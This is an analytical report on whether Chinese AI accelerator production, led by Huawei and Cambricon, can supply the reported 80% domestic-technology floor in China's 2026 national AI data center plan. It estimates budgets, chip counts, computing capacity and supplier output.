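# Can Chinese chip production meet the 80% domestic target of China's 2026 AI data center plan?

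## What does the plan ask for, and why was its timeline doubted?

China's draft plan for a national AI data center network, first reported in June 2026, calls for spending about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, with at least 80% of the data centers' technology coming from Chinese suppliers. The most important component in these data centers is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market for accelerators, and since 2022 the US government has limited which of them it may sell to China. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, design their own accelerators but rely heavily on one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, to produce them. Whether China can meet the 80% target therefore depends largely on what Chinese factories can produce.

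### The report of 9 June 2026

Almost everything known about the plan's terms comes from one Bloomberg story, *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, was drafting the plan with other agencies. State telecom carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers and connect them to one another. The money would come mainly from sovereign debt, including special government bonds that typically run for more than ten years, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supplement it.

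Local suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of "technology such as AI chips", which could mean a share of chips, equipment or spending. On any of these readings, Nvidia and its American rival AMD would lose most of the business. The 2 trillion yuan excludes the power grid and spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent on their own data centers. The planners want to integrate the grid with the project, which could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

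The spending covers five years, while 2028 is when the government wants scattered facilities linked into one network, so that a company in Shanghai could send a job to machines in Gansu. An earlier official action plan on connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, had already set 2028 for basic standardised interconnection of public computing power across the country. Linking the facilities takes fibre, common protocols and scheduling software, and it can go ahead with however many accelerators are in place. The reported terms therefore don't require Chinese factories to deliver five years' worth of chips by 2028, though a network linked on time but short of accelerators would be of limited use.

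Bloomberg's sources said the plan was still in early discussions and could change. The NDRC, the finance ministry and the two carriers did not respond to requests for comment. Other outlets covered the story within hours, but they were summarising Bloomberg, so their reports are not independent evidence. Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) dropped some of this caution and described China as "committing" the money, while The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) kept the warning that details could change.

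*China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), published by the China specialists at Trivium China the day after Bloomberg's story, argued that the headline figure was not new. In January 2025 the NDRC, the National Data Administration and the industry ministry had jointly issued guidelines for national data infrastructure, and at the launch officials projected that the work would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also called the sum "peanuts", since it came to roughly $60 billion a year when the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone. The objection to the figure is sound, and a projection of what a policy will "drive" is also weaker than a budget. If the 2 trillion yuan began as such a projection, it is a poor guide to how much hardware anyone has agreed to buy. But Trivium did not trace the 80% floor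 back to the 2025 guidelines, and the floor is the part that matters for chip production.

### What the government has said since

As of early December 2026, the Chinese government does not appear to have published the plan or any national document with an 80% clause for AI chips. But it has said a good deal about the network, and some of that does not fit well with Bloomberg's account.

On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, put new direct investment in computing networks at 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030, twice the 2 trillion reported by Bloomberg, and said that it would come mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reported for the official Science and Technology Daily that the figure is an estimate by unnamed "relevant institutions". At the same press conference Jiang put power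 grid investment at more than 5 trillion yuan, which brings the official total for grid and computing to over 9 trillion, against Bloomberg's "at least" 5 trillion. Bloomberg's 2 trillion excludes private firms while the NDRC's 4 trillion includes them, which may partly explain the gap, but no official has reconciled the figures.

It is less clear who will pay. Bloomberg described a programme funded mainly by government debt. Nine days later another NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, with the commission coordinating and giving policy guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "enterprise" in Chinese official usage includes state-owned companies. The state broadcaster's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (央视, 2026)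 listed the three state carriers ahead of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among the enterprises rushing into the 4 trillion yuan market. China Mobile put 15.6 billion yuan into its computing network in the first half of 2026, and in November it announced more than 100 billion for 2027, according to *10万亿级大棋局* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News article on the NetEase (网易) portal. Spending 2 trillion yuan over five years would average 400 billion a year, so this one carrier's 2027 budget would equal more than a quarter of the annual average. The use of special government bonds remains unconfirmed.

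An official text may still come. The computing network is one of the "Six Networks", an infrastructure programme that also covers water, power, communications, underground pipes and logistics, and Jiang said in July that the NDRC was working with other departments on a dedicated plan for each. In August the NDRC and the transport ministry issued the logistics plan with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. It aims to cut logistics costs to 13.1% of GDP by 2030, according to 魏's Xinhua report *两部门印发《物流网建设实施方案》* (2026). The communications plan followed in late November. It provides for a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, according to *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构* (2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Such a platform is part of what the 2028 link-up needs, but the government has not yet issued the computing plan itself.

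The cabinet discussed the computing network on 11 September at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The official summary, Xinhua's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施，积极推进关键技术和装备研发应用*, calls for developing and applying key technologies and equipment and for making better use of the market. It does not specify a share for domestic suppliers.

Below cabinet level, the preference for Chinese chips is explicit, though still without a quota. Guangdong province, home to Huawei, published its own computing plan on 26 November. The plan encourages computing centers to give priority to domestic chips and aims to narrow the "generational gap" between single Chinese chips and the international leaders. Its 80% target for 2028 is for the share of green electricity in data centers, not domestic chips, according to 证券时报's *利好来了，事关万亿赛道* (2026).

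Procurement may be better evidence than any of these texts. China Mobile's tender for AI "supernodes" (large groups of accelerators wired together to work as one machine) was its biggest ever for such equipment, and all five bidders offered systems built around domestic chips, according to the same Shanghai Securities News article. 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reports that the company's general manager, Chen Yangfan, said in September that it would pursue home-grown technology at every level "from chip to model". One of the two carriers that Bloomberg named as operators is thus already buying as though a minimum domestic share were in force, perhaps one above 80%. The missing clause matters less for the direction of policy than for what counts toward the target, the deadline, and who may be exempt.

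### Earlier limits on foreign chips

The 80% floor would continue a tightening of chip-sourcing rules that began in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* describes two earlier steps. In August 2025, Beijing began requiring data centers to source at least half of their chips locally. By November, it had barred foreign accelerators from state-funded projects and had reportedly told the builders of projects less than 30% complete to remove any Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts they had installed.

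The 80% floor looks oddly lenient next to the November ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded projects. The network would seem to be such a project, since the state pays for it mainly with sovereign debt. Either the new floor would relax the ban, the remaining 20% refers to equipment other than accelerators, or the two rules cover different data centers. Neither Bloomberg nor Tom's Hardware says which explanation is correct.

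Beijing was also widening the choice of domestic chips. In May 2026, nine types of Chinese AI chip, from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren, Moore Threads and others, passed a government security review that could allow their use in more sensitive sectors. Washington had by then agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an accelerator about a generation behind Nvidia's best. But Bloomberg reported in June that shipments had not begun, and saw this as a sign of growing Chinese confidence in local substitutes.

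### How an accelerator is made

The doubts about the timeline turn on where production gets stuck, and for that it helps to know the steps.

An accelerator starts as a set of design files. Engineers at a company such as Huawei use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the wiring between them. Most chip designers own no factory, so they send the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. SMIC is China's largest foundry.

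The foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that performs the calculations. It works on wafers, thin silicon discs about 30 centimetres across. Machines project the design onto the wafer with light, one layer at a time, and between exposures other machines etch material away or deposit more. This process takes months. Workers then test the wafer and cut it into individual dies. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer holds only a few dozen, and some always fail. The share that work is called the yield. Two foundries that process the same number of wafers per month can therefore produce very different numbers of usable dies. Names such as "7nm" refer to generations of this technology, and a newer generation fits more transistors into the same area.

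A logic die is of little use without fast memory. The numbers that make up a large AI model do not fit on the die, so the accelerator has to fetch them continually, and slow memory leaves the die idle. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thin memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through it. Specialised memory makers produce HBM in different factories from those that make logic dies.

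The last major step is advanced packaging, in which a factory mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. A mistake here can ruin working parts. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, which goes into a server.

Each accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest part limits output. Suppose a design uses two logic dies and eight memory stacks. A company with 2,000 good dies and 4,800 stacks has enough dies for 1,000 accelerators but enough memory for only 600. If its packaging line can handle only 500, it will build 500, and spending more on the logic foundry would not increase that number.

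### The supply objection

Tom's Hardware applied this kind of reasoning to the plan on 10 June. Raising the money, in its view, was the easy part. Its case that the 2028 timeline could run into the limits of domestic production has four steps:

1. An 80% floor in effect shuts out Nvidia and AMD, so the network can grow only as fast as SMIC can make chips.
2. SMIC has little room to make more. Its most advanced stable process, N+2, is roughly equivalent to 7nm and was running at above 93% of capacity, with rival Chinese designers competing for the same wafers.
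3. Domestic HBM is scarce, which limits how many accelerators Huawei can assemble even when it has the logic dies.
4. Forecasters do not expect the gap to close soon: one estimate has Chinese suppliers covering about 76% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2030.

The second and third steps concern how many accelerators Chinese industry can produce in a given year. The plan's floor, however, is a proportion. If the 80% applies to the number of accelerators, the network can include one foreign accelerator for every four domestic ones, so it can be at most 1.25 times as large as the domestic supply. A carrier that wants 100 accelerators but can get only 60 Chinese ones could add 15 from abroad, assuming it may buy them, for a total of 75. It would meet the floor exactly, but its data center would be three-quarters of the intended size. The 80% rule can therefore be met despite a shortage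 of Chinese chips, but the network will be smaller or finished later unless the government lowers the floor.

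## What would count as 80%, and how many chips would it take?

The limit of 1.25 times domestic supply holds only if officials count accelerators, and Bloomberg's sources did not specify what they would count. Other writers have described the target in different ways, and a buyer could meet one version while missing another. Trivium China took it to mean at least 80% domestic chips. Tom's Hardware wrote "80% homemade silicon" in its headline but referred to 80% of the underlying technology in the article. The Next Web referred to core technology, including AI chips. A month later, in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, Gao (2026) restated the target for Bloomberg as 80% of "core technologies, such as chips".

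### What the 80% could measure

Officials could measure the 80% by spending, number of accelerators or computing power. They could count only AI chips or everything in the data center, including servers, network switches and cooling. They also have to decide whether "domestic" means sold by a Chinese company, designed by one or made in a Chinese factory.

A made-up data center shows how much depends on these choices. Its operator buys 800 Chinese accelerators at $20,000 each and 200 American ones at $30,000 each. An American accelerator does twice as much computing as a Chinese one, roughly the gap that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds between Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The servers, switches, cooling and other equipment cost $18 million and are all Chinese. However, 200 of the Chinese accelerators contain logic dies made in Taiwan, and the operator buys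 the American accelerators through a Chinese server company.

| What officials count | Domestic | Total | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, by seller | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Spending on all equipment, by designer | $34 million | $40 million | 85% |
| Accelerators, by designer | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Spending on accelerators, by designer | $16 million | $22 million | 73% |
| Computing power, by designer (one Chinese accelerator = 1) | 800 | 1,200 | 67% |
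| Accelerators, by where the logic die was made | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |

The domestic share of computing power also depends heavily on which foreign chip the operator buys. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Nvidia's newer B300 at 6.75 times that of the Ascend 950 on the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use. If B300s replaced the 200 older American chips, that share would drop to 37%, although four out of five accelerators would still be Chinese.

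Counting all equipment makes the target much easier to meet, because Chinese companies can supply most of what a data center needs besides accelerators. Suppose accelerators take half of the budget and everything else is Chinese. The other equipment then provides 50 of the required 80 percentage points. The remaining 30 must come from the half spent on accelerators, so 60% of accelerator spending has to be domestic. In general, if accelerators take a fraction *a* of the budget, the required domestic share of accelerator spending is 1 − 0.2/*a*. That share is a third when accelerators take 30% of the budget, and zero when they take 20%.

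The definition of "domestic" matters because a Chinese-branded chip can contain foreign parts. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025. In practice, officials probably count a chip as domestic if a Chinese company designed it. A buyer who treats the list of chips cleared in the May 2026 security review as the definition has no reason to check who made the parts. Counting by designer would help Chinese chip designers, but it would do less to protect the network from further American export controls, which can cut off the supply of foreign dies and memory.

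In July 2026 Gao reported on a Bloomberg Intelligence survey that measured China's progress by share of spending. Sixty executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies said that 30% of their accelerator budgets went to domestic products and that they planned to raise this to 46% over the next 12 months. At the prices in the made-up data center, 46% of the money would buy 56% of the accelerators and 39% of the computing power. The survey also didn't cover the telecom carriers that would run the network, and China Mobile's recent tender suggests that they are much further along in switching to domestic chips.

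### Share against volume

Whatever officials count, an operator can raise the domestic share by buying fewer foreign accelerators. In the made-up data center, Chinese accelerators provide 67% of the computing power. If the operator cancels half of its American order and buys no more Chinese chips, the Chinese share rises to 80%, but the data center has a sixth less computing power.

Share and volume are therefore separate tests. Tencent, which runs WeChat and one of China's largest cloud businesses, ran into the volume problem in 2025, when its capital spending rose only 3%, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed the company's own target. Its president, Martin Lau (刘炽平), blamed the supply of AI chips and told investors that Tencent had long wanted to buy them but could not, according to the China Securities Journal's *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (2026). If every chip Tencent bought had been Chinese, its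 domestic share would have been 100%, but it would still have missed its spending target.

The government has also set a target for volume, in a separate five-year plan for the information and communications sector that the industry ministry published in September 2026. The plan aims for 9,800 exaflops of "intelligent computing power", the official term for capacity suited to AI, by 2030, according to *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026). An exaflop here means a billion billion calculations per second. The target covers the whole country, including private companies, and not just the network. But if the network had the right share of Chinese chips and too few of them, the shortfall would still show up in an official statistic.

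### How many accelerators the budget would buy

No official has said how many accelerators the network needs. The rough estimate below starts from Bloomberg's budget figure and relies on guesses about the share of the budget spent on accelerators and the price of each one.

If half of the $295 billion is spent on accelerators, and 80% of that half on Chinese ones, spending on Chinese accelerators comes to $118 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's strongest accelerator of 2026, but notes that no authoritative price exists. At that price, $118 billion buys 5.9 million accelerators, or 1.2 million a year for five years. If the carriers wanted to install all of them within three years, they would need about 2 million a year. The reported terms do not require this faster pace, but critics of the timeline have it in mind.

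The table repeats the calculation for other accelerator shares. Its last column uses the looser reading, in which the 80% applies to the whole budget and everything except the accelerators is Chinese.

| Accelerators' share of the budget | Domestic accelerator bill | Chinese accelerators needed | Per year over five years | Per year over three years | Needed if the 80% covers the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
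| 30% | $71 billion | 3.5 million | 0.7 million | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 50% | $118 billion | 5.9 million | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 4.4 million |
| 60% | $142 billion | 7.1 million | 1.4 million | 2.4 million | 5.9 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators of several types. At its July press conference, the NDRC singled out a supercomputing site in Zhengzhou with 60,000 domestic AI chips in operation, 刘 reported. The chip count in the middle row of the table would fill almost a hundred sites of that size.

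Neither Bloomberg's sources nor the NDRC has said how the money is divided, so the choice of row rests on indirect evidence, which points both ways. The budget appears to cover faster communications links as well as data centers, which leaves less for chips. Huawei also makes up for weaker accelerators by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system spreads 384 across 16 racks, while Nvidia fits 72 much stronger ones into a single rack, so Huawei needs more cabling, switches and floor space for the same amount of computing. But labour, components and construction cost less in China than in the United States, so accelerators may take a larger share of the total. That share would be nearer to 30% in a programme heavy in fibre and new buildings, and nearer to 60% in one that mostly fills halls with AI servers. The 50% figure is only an assumption between the two.

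The price matters about as much. At $15,000 each, the same $118 billion would buy 7.9 million accelerators, and at $25,000 it would buy 4.7 million. With a fixed budget, lower prices increase the number of chips that factories have to deliver, and higher prices reduce it. Judging the plan by spending alone can therefore be misleading. If a shortage pushed up prices, the carriers could spend the full 2 trillion yuan, give 80% of it to Chinese suppliers and still end up with far fewer machines than they had intended.

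A count of chips also becomes less informative as the chips improve. Under Huawei's published roadmap, performance doubles with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. A carrier that waited for the 970 would need a quarter as many accelerators for the same computing power on paper, though it would surely pay more for each. The 5.9 million figure is best understood as a count of chips of the 2026 standard.

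### What China already has

The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of intelligent computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026). That growth rate is consistent with the ministry's count of 788 exaflops for June 2025, reported in *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (环球网, 2025).

The ministry's 2026 figure counts calculations at FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The same chip can usually do about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and twice as many again with 4-bit ones (FP4), at some loss of accuracy. Chipmakers tend to advertise the faster rates, which have to be converted to FP16 before they can be compared with the national total. 杨 (2026) reported in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that in July Huawei exhibited a system of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips that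 delivers 1 exaflop at FP8 and 2 at FP4. If the usual halving applies, the system delivers about half an exaflop at FP16.

On that basis, 5.9 million accelerators would add about 2,900 exaflops to the national total, which is 1.3 times all the computing capacity China had installed by June 2026. Without the conversion, the addition would appear to be 2.6 times that capacity.

A second official count is about 10% higher. Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400 exaflops for the same date, 50.9% more than at the end of 2025, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). His growth rate fits the 1,590 exaflops that the National Data Administration's annual report gave for December. The gap between the two counts is small compared with the uncertainty about the budget.

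Neither total separates Chinese from foreign chips, which matters if the 80% floor covers the whole network rather than only new purchases. The plan is meant to link existing facilities as well as build new ones, and many existing facilities use Nvidia hardware. If half of the 2,185 exaflops came from foreign chips and all of it joined the network, adding 2,900 exaflops of purely Chinese computing power would bring the domestic share to only 79%. A floor on new purchases is the more natural reading, because Bloomberg's sources described the 80% in terms of which suppliers the project would rely on.

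The ministry's target for 2030 implies much slower growth than China has just had. Going from 2,185 exaflops to 9,800 in four and a half years takes growth of about 40% a year. At the pace of the year to June 2026, China would pass the target around the end of 2027. Either the ministry expects a sharp slowdown or it has picked a number it is confident of beating. Even so, adding the remaining 7,600 exaflops would take nearly 16 million accelerators of the Ascend 950 class, if the ministry is again counting at FP16. Stronger chips later in the decade would reduce that number.

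The national figures also allow a rough check on the accelerators' share of the budget. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks by 2030, which Xinhua converts to $589 billion. Going from 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 9,800 would take 16.8 million Ascend 950DTs, which would cost $336 billion, or 57% of that investment. This calculation combines estimates from three agencies and applies a guessed 2026 price to the whole period. The 57% is probably too high because later chips should do more computing per dollar, but it fits an accelerator share of around half better than it fits 30%.

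Data center space does not seem to be scarce. Operators had filled 71.4% of the rack space in China's computing facilities by the end of June, according to 周 and 唐, although that average covers ordinary data centers as well as those built for AI.

### Who else wants the chips

Both the carriers and private technology companies will buy chips. The plan's 2 trillion yuan excludes the private companies' spending, which has grown quickly since Tencent's disappointing 2025.

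Tencent spent 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it spent 52.8 billion, up 176% from a year earlier and mainly for data centers and AI chips, according to CCTV. Its spending in those two quarters exceeded its total for 2025. At its second-quarter pace, Tencent would spend 211 billion yuan in a full year, more than half of the 400 billion a year that the plan would average. In the first half of the year, China Mobile spent less than a fifth as much on its computing network as Tencent spent in total.

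The other large companies are also spending more. Alibaba's capital spending on computing rose 75% in the second quarter and Baidu's rose 201%, the state broadcaster reported. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the largest buyer. According to a Bloomberg headline from around the time of the plan, it was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion but had not committed to it. If that budget is for one year, it exceeds the $59 billion a year that the whole national plan would average.

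These sums overstate the competition for Chinese chips, because capital spending also pays for buildings, ordinary servers and foreign accelerators, and some of it goes to data centers outside China. But even a fraction of it would raise the estimate. Suppose that the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan consists of the 2 trillion plan and an equal amount of private spending, with half of each going to accelerators. If private companies bought 46% of their accelerators from Chinese suppliers, as the executives in the Bloomberg Intelligence survey intend to, they would need another 3.4 million chips at $20,000 each. Total demand would be 9.3 million over five years, or about 1.9 million a year. If private companies also bought 80% from Chinese suppliers, total demand would be 11.8 million, or 2.4 million a year.

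Buyers and sellers already describe a shortage. Tang Daosheng (汤道生), who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal that the company had never quite had enough computing capacity and that limited supply was still holding back the use of its AI models. Dong Longfei (董龙飞), a senior vice-president of the chip designer Moore Threads, told 杨 that demand exceeded supply across the industry. Dong has an obvious interest in saying so because his company sells chips, but Tencent's missed spending target also suggests a shortage.

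How much this competition hurts the plan depends partly on access to foreign chips. Private companies can buy American accelerators when both governments allow it, but the carriers cannot if the November 2025 ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded projects still applies. Large deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to Tencent or ByteDance would leave more Chinese accelerators for the national network. If those deliveries stay blocked, the carriers and the private companies will bid for the same Chinese chips.

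## Which Chinese companies make AI accelerators, and how many do they ship?

Most buyers of Chinese AI accelerators will buy from Huawei, which made about 800,000 in 2025 and expects to ship about 1.5 million in 2026. Cambricon, the best-known independent designer, aimed for 500,000 in 2026 but will probably fall well short. Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren and the chip units of Baidu and Alibaba also sell accelerators, but their shipments are hard to estimate.

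Shipments are hard to count partly because the listed companies report quarterly revenue but not the number of chips sold, and Huawei is not listed. Estimating chip numbers from revenue requires guessing a price, so most of the unit figures below are rough.

### Huawei's output

The Ascend 950, which succeeds the 910C, comes in two versions built around the same logic die. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is mainly for running finished AI models, while the 950DT has faster memory and is mainly for training new ones.

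Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, close to the 812,000 given in other reports. For 2026, it estimates 1.5 million, made up of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Both 2026 figures depend partly on Huawei's own plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI took the 950PR figure, half of its total, from a press report about those plans.

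The 2026 total also includes 910Cs, which Huawei may not be able to keep making. The 910C depends largely on foreign dies and memory that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up this stockpile in 2026. The 950 depends much more on SMIC for its dies. Without the 910Cs, Huawei's 2026 output would be 1.07 million, which is a better starting point for judging what it can produce in 2027.

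One reported projection puts Huawei's 2026 AI processor revenue at about $12 billion. For 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The product mix probably explains some of the gap, since the 950DT is the strongest model and makes up only about a fifth of the total. The two figures may also cover different things, for instance if the revenue excludes the servers Huawei builds around its chips.

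### The 2027 schedule

Huawei announced earlier launch dates for its next generation of chips at its annual conference, Huawei Connect, on 17 September 2026. David Wang, a rotating chairman, said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). A year earlier, Huawei had promised the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

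| Chip | Schedule given in September 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | On sale, in limited quantities |
| Ascend 950DT | End of 2026 | In testing; volume supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 |
| Ascend 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027 (as the 960) | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027 (as the 960) | Third quarter of 2027 |

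Huawei has moved the training version up by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). But a launch date is a poor guide to volume. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, but in September Huawei still described the quantity on the market as modest. If the 960DT follows the same pattern, it will add little to supply before late 2027.

The chip in Huawei's new 960 system may not provide more computing power per wafer than the 950DT. Huawei's figures for the system work out at about 2 petaflops (million billion calculations per second) per chip at FP8, twice the speed of the 950DT. But Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both generations on the same process, so most of the gain would have to come from putting more silicon into each package. A carrier could then buy half as many accelerators for the same computing power, but SMIC would have to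 process nearly as many wafers.

### Did Huawei cut the size of its Atlas 960?

Some coverage of the conference focused on Huawei's Atlas 960 system, which appeared to have shrunk. In 2025 Huawei announced that it would link up to 15,488 chips, almost twice the Atlas 950's 8,192 (CGTN, 2025). The version Wang launched in September 2026 links up to 4,096. The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) called this a 74% reduction and cited unnamed experts who saw it as a sign of bottlenecks in production capacity and HBM.

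Huawei has not necessarily dropped the larger system. The new product is called the Atlas 960E, and Huawei's launch announcement (2026) introduces it as the first system to use a new kind of optical link, so there could still be a larger model without the "E". *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026), published on the day of the launch, still gave the size as 15,488 chips in 220 racks.

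Even if the cut is real, it is weak evidence of a chip shortage. A customer with 15,488 accelerators can install them as four smaller systems, and Huawei still says its largest clusters can grow to a million processors. Wiring problems or customer demand for smaller systems would explain the change just as well.

### What Xu said about capacity

Eric Xu (徐直军), another rotating chairman of Huawei, gave much better evidence that same day, when he and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, took questions from journalists. Asked about selling the Atlas 950 abroad, Xu said Huawei had no plans for a broad international push because it lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China, according to the transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Some press accounts wrongly attribute the remark to Wang.

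*华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), 梁's account of the same session for the business site Huxiu, words Xu's answer slightly differently, saying that Ascend still falls far short of domestic demand. In both versions, Xu also says that Huawei supplies as many chips as it can produce and wants its suppliers to expand faster.

Chip companies have an interest in talking up demand, but Xu was explaining why Huawei was giving up sales by holding back from foreign markets. Huawei supplies Ascend chips to only a few foreign customers, in small quantities, so exports divert very few chips from the national network.

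Xu's other answers cast some doubt on the figure of 1.5 million. Xu said the 950DT would not ship in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.2 million. Xu also said that the amount of 950PR on the market was "not very large", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to ship 750,000 in the year. Xu may have meant relative to demand, though, and said that current supply is already large-scale compared with Huawei's older telecom and IT businesses. The 1.5 million is best treated as the upper end of what Huawei will deliver in 2026.

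The closest Huawei has come to giving a shipment count is Xu's statement that it had shipped more than 1,000 of an older system, which has 384 910C processors. If all were full, those systems would contain at least 384,000 accelerators. That is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for 2025 but does not confirm it, since the shipments may span two years and not every Ascend chip goes into one of these systems. AsiaOne reported more than 370 customers and noted that Wang did not break down the shipments.

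Xu said supply and demand for AI hardware should balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps later in China. That is after the government's 2028 date for linking the network. When a journalist asked which step was holding back Ascend production, Xu did not name one but cited worldwide shortages of components such as memory and optical modules.

### Who is waiting for Huawei's chips

Over the next two years, Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each would need a cluster of about 200,000 accelerators, for a total of 1.2 to 1.4 million, or roughly everything Huawei makes in a year. Liao sells the chips and may be overestimating demand. But Huawei (2026) announced in September that it was already deploying a cluster on this scale, an Atlas 950 installation with 256,000 cards.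 If the cards are all 950DTs, its customer will take the equivalent of 80% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Some of these laboratories may rent clusters from the state carriers, in which case the same accelerators would serve both the laboratories and the national network. If the laboratories build their own clusters, the carriers will have to wait for accelerators or pay more for them.

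Huawei has meanwhile become the market leader. Xu said that, on the data Huawei could gather, Ascend had passed Nvidia in China, but conceded that Nvidia's share there is hard to measure. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) had already described Huawei and other Chinese makers as overtaking Nvidia in June. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) projects that Ascend will have roughly 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026, but the article is on a minor website, so the figure deserves little weight. China could still have a shortage of chips even if Huawei holds a large share of the market.

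### Cambricon

Cambricon's (寒武纪) main accelerators are the Siyuan 590 and 690. Bloomberg reported that the company aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be 590s and 690s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, that would be more than triple its 2025 output, which implies that it made fewer than about 167,000 in 2025. SMIC makes the dies for both chips, and Bloomberg put the yield on the largest die at about 20%.

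Cambricon's revenue is not growing fast enough to suggest that it will meet the target. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, 107% more than a year earlier, according to 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). If its average price has not changed, deliveries have grown at the same rate. Applied to the previous year's output of at most 167,000, that rate would give at most about 345,000 for 2026, or 70% of the target.

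The implied price is another reason to doubt the target of 500,000 accelerators. If Cambricon's fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's 3.53 billion yuan, its revenue for the year will be about 13 billion yuan. Selling 500,000 accelerators for that sum would mean an average price of 26,000 yuan, or less than $4,000. That seems too low for a company whose best chips are meant to replace Nvidia's, though it is possible if small, cheap chips made up much of the target.

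Cambricon may be producing more than it sells. At the end of September it held inventory worth 11.67 billion yuan, up 3.4 billion in one quarter and more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Its notes payable, a form of short-term debt to suppliers, rose from 351 million yuan at the end of 2025 to nearly 5 billion. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets the inventory and the debt as a sign that the company is locking in manufacturing capacity and stocking up for later deliveries.

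Part of Cambricon's output may be sitting idle, which Tom's Hardware had warned could happen for lack of memory. Advance payments from customers also fell in the third quarter, from 188 million yuan to 141 million, which would be unexpected if buyers were competing to reserve chips. But the sums are too small to prove anything, and a customer as large as ByteDance may refuse to pay in advance.

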